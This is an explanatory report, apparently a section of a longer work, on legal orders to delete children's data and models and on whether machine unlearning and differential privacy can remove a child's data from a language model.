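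Everalbum paid no fine. Rohit Chopra, then an agency commissioner, regretted this in a statement attached to the settlement and explained that the agency usually couldn't seek penalties for a first deception of this kind. He called the deletion of the models "an important course correction". In 2019 the commissioners had voted three to two for a settlement with Google and YouTube. He said that settlement let the companies keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained data on children.

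More is known about compliance here than in the other two cases, though nearly all of it comes from the company. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed a sworn report in May 2022 saying it had sent the agency statements confirming all the deletions on time. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020. The face recognition software it was selling by then was trained on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers who had promised to obtain consent. The agency could demand records and interviews, but it has published no independent test showing that the old models are gone.

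Paravision also reported that its software ranked among the best in the world, so losing its models did not destroy the company. It could find other faces to train on, and it kept its engineers and whatever they had learned from building the earlier models.

### The Kurbo order

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed its Kurbo app to children as young as eight. The app recorded their food intake, activity and weight, along with their names, email addresses and birth dates. The FTC alleged that from 2014 to 2019 the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. Hundreds of users who had made that claim later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and Kurbo let them keep using the app. It kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked to have it deleted.

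Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes the order a federal court approved on March 3, 2022. WW and Kurbo had to pay $1.5 million and destroy the children's data they had collected, unless they notified a parent and the parent agreed to let them keep it. In future, they had to delete a child's data within a year of the child's last use of the app. They also had to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" children's personal information from Kurbo, and confirm under penalty of perjury that they had done so.

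This was the first time the agency had ordered the destruction of models in a COPPA case, but it is not clear that any such models existed. The law firm notes that the complaint did not accuse the companies of training algorithms on the data, and that nobody had identified a model the order would cover. No public record appears to show whether the companies deleted one. For the children, the important part of the order was the deletion of their recorded body weights and food diaries, because an insurer or a blackmailer could have understood those without any model.

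The order shows the problem with leaving the choice to parents. A girl who joined Kurbo at eight in 2014 was sixteen when the court approved the order, but her parent could let the company keep her weight records from primary school, and she had no say. If the parent never replied, the company had to delete the records, so the default did protect her.

### The European cases

European regulators have imposed larger fines over children's data than the FTC usually does, but have mostly ordered companies to change how they operate. Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many of the largest cases because companies such as Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters there. In September 2022 it fined Meta €405 million over Instagram. Instagram had let teenagers switch to business accounts, which could show their phone numbers or email addresses to anyone, and had made the accounts of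 users aged 13 to 17 public by default.

A year later the commission fined TikTok €345 million for similar reasons. In the second half of 2020, TikTok made children's accounts public by default and let adults link their accounts to a child's without verifying that they were the child's parents. The commission gave TikTok three months to comply with the law. Both companies challenged the decisions, and no final ruling on either fine appears to have been published.

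Neither decision required the company to delete the children's data, which makes some sense because the main fault was exposing it. A teenager might well want to keep her Instagram account but hide her phone number from strangers. Deleting the data also wouldn't have removed any copies that strangers had already made.

The Italian authority has dealt with chatbots more directly. In February 2023 it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in Replika, a companion app, partly because the app had no effective check on users' ages. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million but did not order the company to delete the model behind the app. It also opened a new investigation into how Luka had trained that model.

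In March 2023 the same authority blocked OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI got the service restored by giving users more information and asking their ages. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to report a data breach and lacking age checks to protect children under 13. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, which had been the best-known European penalty for training a large language model on personal data.

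In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board said that European regulators could order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data, or even the model itself, if that was proportionate.

### Whether an order has reached a large language model

No regulator or court appears to have made a company destroy a large language model because it was trained on unlawfully obtained personal data. Everalbum's models recognised faces, and nobody has identified the models covered by the Kurbo and Edmodo orders. The FTC has also ordered deletion in two cases outside children's data, neither of which involved a language model. One covered algorithms built by Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data for political advertising, and the other covered face recognition models used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

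The attorneys general's request to keep models trained on sensitive chats out of the Character.AI sale comes closer, but even if the judge granted it, the bankrupt company would still hold the models. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI might eventually lead to a stronger order, because it directly challenges training on children's disclosures. Several states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, but a claim that a chatbot harmed its users would not by itself be much reason to destroy the model. The states would have a stronger case for destroying it if they also showed that OpenAI had taken or used the training data unlawfully.

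By comparison, Anthropic agreed in a 2025 copyright settlement to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated copies of books it had downloaded. The settlement did not require it to destroy any model.

### Whether destroying a model is proportionate

The argument for destroying models is that a company could otherwise benefit from breaking the law by deleting the chats and keeping the model trained on them. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* points out that the Kurbo order went further than other COPPA remedies by preventing companies from benefiting from the data later. Under the Alexa order, by contrast, Amazon could keep models it had already made.

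Davis Wright Tremaine objects that the Kurbo order punished WW for a use of the data that nobody had alleged. The objection seems weak here. If WW had built no models with the data, the order to delete them had no effect, and if it had built some, it had used data it had no right to keep. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a business-oriented legal group, asked a harder question about Everalbum: does an order to delete a model destroy the company's intellectual property rights or only one use of them? If the company keeps its code and may train the same design again on lawful data, it loses the weights but not the invention.

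The objection is much stronger for a large language model, in which children's data may be a tiny share of the whole. A company that is thinking only about money will compare what it gains by breaking the law with what it can expect to lose:

expected profit = gain − (chance of being caught × penalty)

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to its developer, and unlawfully collected children's chats make up 0.1 percent of the training data. If all the data contributed equally, the chats would account for $1 million of that value. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of being caught, a fine of $20 million reduces its expected profit from the chats to zero, since 5 percent of $20 million is $1 million. Destroying the model would cost the developer $1 billion, fifty times the fine needed to remove the incentive. It would also take the model away from millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

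Now suppose a toy company has a small model worth $2 million, and 90 percent of its training data consists of unlawful recordings of children. The company gains $1.8 million from those recordings. With a 5 percent chance of being caught and losing the whole model, its expected loss is only $100,000, so it still comes out $1.7 million ahead on average. Destroying the model is therefore far too harsh a penalty for the large developer but too weak on its own for the toy company, which should also pay a substantial fine.

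The assumption that all data contributes equally is rough. A few thousand real conversations with lonely fifteen-year-olds might shape a companion app more than a billion web pages do. Developers usually add such data by fine-tuning a general model, and they often keep the earlier version. A regulator could then order the company to destroy the fine-tuned model and go back to the general one. This would remove most of what the company gained from the data, and cost it far less than losing both models.

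If the children's data went into the general model from the start, the regulator could give the company a deadline to replace it with one trained without that data. Large developers replace their main models often, so a deadline a year away might add little to their work. The order would also have to bar the company from training the new model on the old one's answers, which could pass on much of what the old model had learned. The phrase "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum and Kurbo orders might already bar this, but it could also require the company to destroy every later model in a family because of a few chats in the first one's training data.

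These orders depend on knowing which data went into which model. The threat of losing a model gives a careful company good reason to keep children's data separate and record where it came from, but it also gives a careless company a reason not to keep records that a regulator could use against it. A regulator can correct this by presuming that a model used the unlawful data unless the company shows otherwise. Engineers have also tried to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, which would make destroying the model unnecessary if it worked reliably.

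### What the adult gets

A girl who joined Musical.ly at ten in 2016 would now be twenty. The 2019 order may have led the company to delete her data, but probably not if she had given a false age. She would have received none of the $5.7 million penalty, because COPPA fines go to the US Treasury. Meta's payments will go to the states.

Private lawsuits are more likely to pay the people whose data was taken. IAPP's *Federal court approves $1.1M TikTok settlement over COPPA allegations* (2022) describes a $1.1 million settlement for Americans who had registered with TikTok or Musical.ly while under 13. Even if only 100,000 people claimed, each would get $11 before legal fees. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Consumers Win Final Order Advancing Kids' Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that Judge Wu let most claims go ahead under state law in a potentially larger case, a proposed class action over TikTok's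 use of children's data. In Europe, Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm from a breach, including distress, if they can show they suffered it.

Deleting stored data does the most to protect a child once she is an adult, since a company can't leak, sell or hand over what it no longer has. The order against Everalbum, for example, required the company to delete both photographs and numerical descriptions of faces. Software can often still recognise a child's face eight years later, so either could have been used to identify her as an adult.

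Destroying a model does much less for her directly, because a large model is unlikely to reproduce anything she said. She benefits mostly if the model was built to judge people like her. If Kurbo had trained a model to predict which overweight children would stay overweight, for instance, it could have scored her again as an adult. Destroying other models mainly helps later children, because it gives companies less reason to take their data.

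A deletion order may also erase messages that a former user, now an adult, would have wanted to keep. None of the orders described here is known to have offered these users a copy first. The regulator could require the company to contact them, tell them what it holds, and give them ninety days to download it before the deletion. This would cost the company little, and it would let former users know that the records exist, which they may never learn if the regulator only fines the company.

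## Machine unlearning as a remedy

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. If it worked reliably, a company could remove Nora's childhood chats from its model when she asked at 25, without destroying the model for everyone else.

### What counts as unlearning

The ideal result is the model the company would have had if it had trained from scratch without Nora's chats. Comparing the two models weight by weight would settle nothing, because training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Researchers therefore compare how likely each procedure is to produce any given model. Write A for training, U for unlearning, D for all the data and N for Nora's chats. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

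Pr[U(A(D), N) is in S] = Pr[A(D without N) is in S]

Someone examining the finished model could then only guess whether Nora's chats had been part of its training. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this requires much more than matching answers to a list of test questions.

An output filter blocks an answer without changing the model's weights. A company could use one to stop its chatbot from saying anything about Nora's mother, but a user might get round it by rephrasing the question. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about models that sort things into categories. Hiding a deleted category removes it from the answers, but the deleted data still influences how the model chooses among the other categories.

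A filter also needs a description of what to block. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it. Some suppression methods keep the unwanted material in a searchable database so that software can recognise it and instruct the model not to reveal it. For Nora, that would create a new record of what she wanted erased.

Exact unlearning can also change less than people expect. A model that never saw Nora's chats may still complete "my mum is back in" with "hospital" because it learned the phrase from other people. If a chatbot is revealing something private about her to strangers, a filter is the right emergency measure, though not a form of unlearning, because a company can install one in an hour.

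### Retraining a small part of the model

Retraining from scratch without Nora's chats meets the definition perfectly, but doing so for every request would be far too expensive for a large model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. With 20 shards, it works like this:

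1. The company divides its training data at random into 20 equal parts, called shards, and puts each person's data in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the 20 models exchange nothing.
3. It feeds each shard to its model in slices, and saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
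5. When Nora asks for removal, it deletes her data, reloads the copy saved before her slice, and retrains that one model from there.

The other 19 models were not trained on her data, so they don't need retraining. One request therefore means retraining on at most 5 percent of the data. Slicing adds a smaller saving, cutting the average retraining time by a third at best.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If each request affects one of the 20 shards at random, each shard has a 19 in 20 chance of being unaffected by it, so after K requests an average of 20 × (19/20)^K shards remain untouched.

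| Requests handled together | Shards untouched, on average | Share of data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99% |

After 100 requests, the company might as well retrain everything. Handling them one at a time would be worse, because retraining on 5 percent of the data a hundred times takes as much computation as five full training runs. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helps only while there are fewer requests than about three times the number of shards. They expected requests to be rare, and cited Google figures suggesting about one per million items of data. But at that rate, a service with 100 million users would get 100 requests.

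Using more shards would reduce the computation needed for retraining, but it makes the models less accurate because each learns from less data. Even on simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model's top five guesses included the correct label for about 93 percent of photographs without SISA. SISA lowered that share by an average of 16 percentage points.

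Splitting the whole training set of a large language model this way therefore looks unattractive, but the method suits fine-tuning better. When the researchers started with a model already trained on public images and sharded only the later data into ten parts, the loss on the same measure was under one point. A toy company could take a general language model and fine-tune it on children's chats in shards. It could then fully remove a child's chats from the part it had trained itself, but not any information about the child in the general model.

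Such a company would have to put all of a child's conversations in one shard. If it scattered Nora's 1,000 conversations at random over 20 shards, her deletion request would almost certainly affect every shard. The company could also put all minors in a few shards, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest doing with people who are likely to ask for deletion. A regulator's order covering every child would then affect only those shards. But if the models' outputs are combined by majority vote, eighteen models trained on adults would outvote two trained on children, and the product might serve children badly.

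According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the standard guarantee also requires that people's deletion requests do not depend on the models they have seen. But someone may ask for deletion because a chatbot repeated something she once told it. The paper shows that a company can restore a guarantee by choosing the contents of each shard independently of the others.

Replaying the training is another exact method. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes as it trains. To remove some examples, it goes back to a checkpoint from before the model saw them and repeats the rest of the run with blanks in their place. In a test on a model with about 2.8 billion weights, the system removed a random 5 percent of the data, and every weight matched those from a separate run without the examples. The company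 must have kept the log and a suitable checkpoint from the start, so it cannot use this method on a model trained in the ordinary way. If the deleted examples are spread throughout the run, as years of a child's chats might be, the company has to repeat nearly all of it.

### Changing a finished model

Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust it for much less money. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It moves each weight in the direction that increases the error on the passages to remove:

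new weight = old weight + (step size × slope of the error on Nora's chats)

If training had raised the probability of "hospital" from 0.02 to 0.021, gradient ascent would push it down again. But the error keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Running it for too long damages the model's ability to write anything, so developers often add a second term that rewards the model for doing well on other text.

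Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows the pushing down. It compares the probability the current model gives to a passage with the probability the original model gave it. If r is the first divided by the second, NPO minimises

loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. The force on each passage, compared with gradient ascent, is 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). With β at 1, the force starts at full strength, when r is 1. Once the passage is a tenth as likely as before, the force has fallen to 0.18, and at a hundredth it is 0.02. The method therefore mostly leaves a passage alone once its probability has dropped far enough.

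Certified removal comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is a relaxed version of the exact definition:

Pr[U(A(D), N) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without N) is in S] + δ

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the unlearned model from one trained without Nora. In 2020, Guo and colleagues proposed reaching this standard with a single calculated correction, plus random noise to hide whatever error remains. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, derive a closely related correction. In its simplest form it is

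new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the slope of the error on the deleted data, and H measures how sharply the error on the remaining data curves.

Suppose a model is a single number that predicts how many minutes a child will talk to a toy, and the company fits it to three children who talked for 2, 4 and 9 minutes. Minimising half the squared error gives the average, 5. To remove the child who talked for 9 minutes, the company calculates g as 5 − 9 = −4. Each remaining child contributes 1 to H, so H is 2. The corrected number is 5 + (−4 ÷ 2) = 3, which is exactly the average of 2 and 4.

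The correction is exact here because the error forms a simple bowl, which a language model's error does not. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez note in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2026) that newer certified methods can handle neural networks, but that the noise they add can noticeably reduce accuracy as models grow.

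*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) describes another option for companies that saved earlier versions of their model. The company takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data, trains it briefly on that data, and records how its weights change. It then subtracts a multiple of that change from the finished model. This often worked better than existing methods, even with a checkpoint from hundreds of billions of training tokens earlier, but it doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is removed.

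### How researchers test the result

The best-known test, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about all of them, then try to remove what it learned about 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. Because the authors are fictional, the model's information about them can come only from this training, and the researchers can train a second model without the removed authors for comparison. A good method must remove the information about those authors and leave the rest intact. MUSE, another test, uses real books and news. It checks whether a model can still recite the removed text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. It also checks whether the model stays useful and whether the method still works with larger deletions and repeated requests.

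Membership tests check for the last kind of leak. A tester tries to tell passages that were in the training data from similar ones that were not, often by checking which ones the model finds unusually easy to predict. A score of 0.5 means the tester is only guessing. Xu and colleagues describe a medical chatbot for which unlearning reduced this score from 0.637 to 0.552. The chatbot still answered 73 percent of the questions about the removed items correctly, so the two kinds of test can give quite different impressions of how well unlearning worked.

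Unlearning can also fail by suppressing text too strongly. If a model gives Nora's sentences a much lower probability than a model that never saw them would, a tester can tell that they were removed. In one comparison that Xu and colleagues discuss, a method strongly suppressed the unwanted text but scored badly on privacy for this reason. Its ranking improved when the researchers left privacy out of the total.

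Rezaei and colleagues show that a common test of unlearning, which scores an answer by the words it shares with the true one, can count an answer as remembered when it has the right format but the wrong fact. They instead had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was closer to the true one or to the answer given by a model trained without the data.

### Knowledge that comes back

A high unlearning score may not last. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 at removing two of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark from a small model, while seven other methods scored between 0.220 and 0.828. But the scores of both BLADE and the runner-up fell when the researchers trained the model on the removed material again.

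Other work found the same weakness. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all of a model's removed knowledge of hazardous biology returned after 200 steps of further training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the knowledge eventually returned with every method it tested. After ten passes through the attacker's data, the recovery score was 0.752 for the best method, 0.820 for NPO, and 0.999 for RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals when it reads the unwanted material. A few methods seem more resistant than they are. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some models that regained little accuracy had stopped working properly, while those treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points under a modest attack.

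According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), most unlearning methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, which further training easily restores, and leave the weaker ones nearly untouched. Changing the weaker patterns made the removal last longer.

These results need care when applied to Nora. In many of the experiments, the attacker trained the model again on the removed text itself, but somebody who already has Nora's chats doesn't need to extract them. Any model will also learn a text it is trained on, even if the text is new to it, so the useful comparison is with a model retrained without the text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO relearned the material quickly, while the retrained model was the slowest of all, so the approximate methods had left some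 trace of the material in the model.

A company's own updates are the more realistic danger to her. Further training on related material can unintentionally bring back what the company removed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that a company can reapply the same correction after each update with little computation, provided it still controls the model. It can't do that for a model whose weights other people have downloaded.

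Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which engineers call quantisation. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the size of each rounding step as

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ 2^(number of bits)

For weights between −1 and 1, rounding to 4 bits gives steps of 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.300 to 0.310. Both values round to 0.250, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.008, so the two values round to different numbers. Unlearning methods designed to avoid damaging the model make small changes, which rounding is most likely to erase.

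The return of removed knowledge after compression looks easier to fix than relearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on MUSE after 4-bit compression. For news articles, the score for reciting removed text rose from 1.10 to 5.79 and the score for knowing its contents rose from 19.37 to 28.80, but for books neither score rose. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge at either 8 or 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the failures to unlearned models in which a tiny shift in the weights restores the old answers, and reduces them by steering unlearning towards more stable solutions. A company that puts a compressed model in a toy should at least test that version rather than the original.

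### When matching a retrained model is impossible

Companies train language models in stages, for example on general text first, then on instructions, then on safe behaviour. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models put through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights, even if they behave alike. This is a problem for many approximate unlearning methods, which use only the data to be removed and ignore the order of training.

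The researchers proved for a simple kind of model that gradient ascent makes such differences grow exponentially. If part of the difference between two models grows by 10 percent a step, for example, it is 117 times larger after 50 steps. Both models should end up behaving like the same retrained model, but they are then too far apart for both to match it, so the method fails for at least one of them.

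The team then tested language models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They trained each model in the same four stages, but changed the position of one stage and afterwards tried to make the model unlearn it. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the log probability of the unwanted answers by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. The damage to the models' mathematical ability varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. In a separate test, under four of six orders, the model stopped using the exact wording the researchers had targeted but still expressed the same thing in other words.

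The proof covers gradient ascent on simple models, and the experiments cover methods that use only the data being removed. Neither rules out sharding, replay, or methods that also use the remaining data. A company with good training records can therefore still aim to match a model retrained without the data. A company that kept no records, or that took over somebody else's model, has much less reason to claim success.

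### Removing one child's data

All these methods assume that the company knows exactly which data to remove. For Nora, identifying that data is probably the hardest part. Her chats may be under her father's email address, on a school account and in a cousin's tablet history, and a friend may have typed the same news about her mother. Addae and colleagues point out that a child's data in these applications may also be stored in caches and embeddings.

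Deletion can easily miss the summaries a chatbot makes of its stored entries. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 chat histories and then deleted the original entries from the chatbot's memory. The summaries of those entries still leaked secrets, with a worst leakage rate of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the leakage, and only deleting or blanking out everything ended it. A company that removes Nora's chats from its model's weights but leaves "mother had cancer" in her saved memories has done little to remove that information.

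Identifying the person gets harder with time. A company may have removed names and account numbers before training. This protects Nora from anyone who reads the file, but it also prevents the company from finding her passages. The company could keep a locked index that links each account to its training passages by a random code, but that index would be sensitive and would have to last for decades to help her as an adult.

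Deleting the chats before unlearning creates another difficulty, because gradient ascent, NPO and certified removal all need the text they are supposed to remove. If Nora has the company delete her chats at 20 and asks for unlearning at 25, the company will no longer have the text it needs unless she kept a copy.

Removing isolated facts may not be enough either. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) studies models that handle pictures and text, and argues that forgetting someone means breaking the links between the person's name, face and personal details. A model that no longer names Nora's school when asked might still name it when shown a photograph of her.

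Voice-cloning systems can imitate people they never trained on, so a system retrained without Nora's recordings could still copy her. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) instead trains the system to answer in some other voice when someone asks it to imitate a particular speaker. This blocks a use of her voice, which may be what she wants, but the system has to recognise the voice first, and a recording of her at six won't match her voice at 25.

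A test of unlearning can reward the wrong result in speech recognition. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) removes one speaker from a speech recogniser and measures how many of that person's words it then gets wrong. A recogniser trained without that person's recordings would still understand them about as well as it understands any other stranger. If unlearning makes it much worse than that, the extra errors give the person no more privacy and make the recogniser less useful to them.

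Removing data from one model does not remove it from models already derived from that model. Companies often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memorised text passes from teacher to student. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but an ordinary small model had not, the student had memorised only 18, or 0.9 percent. Students inherited 2.7 times as many when they learned from the teacher's written answers instead of the probabilities it assigned to possible next words.

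That is reassuring about word-for-word copies of Nora's messages, but less so about subtler influences, such as a companion app's skill at keeping lonely teenagers talking. Distillation is meant to pass on that kind of ability. A company would have to list every student and successor model and deal with each one separately.

Unlearning can also put people's privacy at risk. Xu and colleagues note that comparing versions of a model from before and after a removal can reveal what the company removed. If a company issued a new version the day after Nora's request, somebody with both versions could look for her data in the differences between them. Handling many requests together makes this harder. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) cites earlier research showing that removing one person's data can make another person's data easier to detect, so Nora's request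 might slightly weaken another child's privacy.

Finally, Nora would want proof that her data was gone. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that inspecting the model's weights can't provide it, since different training data can produce the same weights and the same data can produce different ones. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* adds that low leakage shows only that the test questions failed to recover the information. An auditor can examine the company's code and logs, which is fairly convincing for sharding or replay. For approximate methods, the auditor could add invented children's chats to the training data, ask the company to unlearn half of them, and compare that half with similar chats left out of training. If the auditor could still tell the two groups apart, the method would have failed. This would test the company's method but could not prove that Nora's own data had been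 removed.

### Preventing the problem with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one contribution can change a model. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) is in S]

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, adding one record to the training data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. If a model trained without a certain chat had a 1 percent chance of revealing some fact about Nora, adding the chat could raise that chance to at most about 1.105 percent. Developers usually achieve a slightly looser version of this guarantee by capping each record's effect on each training step and adding random noise.

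The word "record" is where this protection can fail a child. Suppose a company treats each conversation as one record, with ε at 0.1, and Nora has 1,000 conversations. Going from a data set with all her conversations to one with none takes 1,000 changes of one record each. Every change can multiply the probability by up to e^0.1, so the limits multiply:

(e^0.1)^1,000 = e^(0.1 × 1,000) = e^100, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³

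The bound for Nora as a person is therefore 100, not 0.1. The 1 percent chance could rise to 2.7 percent after ten conversations and 20 percent after thirty. By the forty-seventh of her thousand conversations, the limit has passed 100 percent, so the bound no longer guarantees any protection, although the model will not necessarily reveal her secrets.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee, an ε of at most 2, applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, which seriously protects a fact that appears in a single passage. But if Nora wrote 780,000 tokens during her childhood, they would fill more than 760 passages, and the bound on ε for all her writing would exceed 1,500.

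A company that trains on children's chats should therefore apply the differential privacy guarantee per child. It would treat two data sets as neighbours if they differ only in one child's chats, however many there are, and cap the combined effect of those chats on the model. This requires more noise or data from more children, and makes the model less accurate. A simpler approach is to use only a few conversations from each child. If the privacy-loss bound is 0.1 per conversation, using 20 conversations gives a bound of 2 for the child.

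Even differential privacy protects only what Nora herself contributes. If her brother also wrote about their mother's chemo, his chats are part of his record, and Nora's protection doesn't cover them. If she had three accounts that the company couldn't connect, she counts as three people, and the bound on her privacy loss is three times as large. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a company from learning that children with a sick parent tend to fall behind at school and applying that to her, since the pattern would be there without her data.

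A model trained with per-person differential privacy already meets the certified standard for any one person, with the same ε, before that person asks to be removed. When a thousand people ask, the bounds add up as they did for Nora's conversations, and the company has to do more to meet the standard. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of unlearning because it leaves every person some influence on the model. Reducing ε to zero would remove that influence, but then the model could learn nothing from anybody.

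The main advantage of differential privacy for the adult is that she doesn't have to do anything. Unlearning helps someone who remembers the chatbot, can prove which account was hers and knows that the company trained on it. Differential privacy also protects someone who has forgotten the chatbot, as Theo forgot his "therapist" character.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues combine the two ideas by training a base model on data protected by differential privacy or a form of anonymisation, then fine-tuning it on the original data to make it more accurate. When somebody asks for removal, they return to the base model and fine-tune it again without that person's original data. They argue that this satisfies the GDPR because the regulation does not cover properly anonymised data. They tested the method on tables of data and images with fairly small models, so it is unknown how much computation a large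 language model would need.

### What a company can promise the adult today

The answer depends on which copy of her data she is asking about, and on what the company did before she asked.

| What Nora asks about | What the company can credibly promise |
|---|---|
| A small model it fine-tuned in shards, or with a full training log | Exact removal, which an auditor can check |
| A model trained with per-person differential privacy | A known limit on her influence, without any request |
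| A large model trained in the ordinary way | Tests showing that the model is less likely to repeat her words, but no proof that her influence has gone |
| The next model it trains from scratch | None of her chats in the training data, if it has found and deleted every copy |
| Weights or distilled models that other people hold | Nothing |

Most chatbots run on large models trained in the ordinary way, and for these models, current methods cannot support a company's claim to Nora that it has "removed her data from the model." The company could truthfully say that it has deleted her chats, that the model did not complete them when tested, and that it will leave them out of every later model and retire the current one by a certain date.

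If the company can't unlearn her data promptly, it should delete the chats stored under her name anyway. Keeping them for years in case a better unlearning method appears would endanger her more than the model does.
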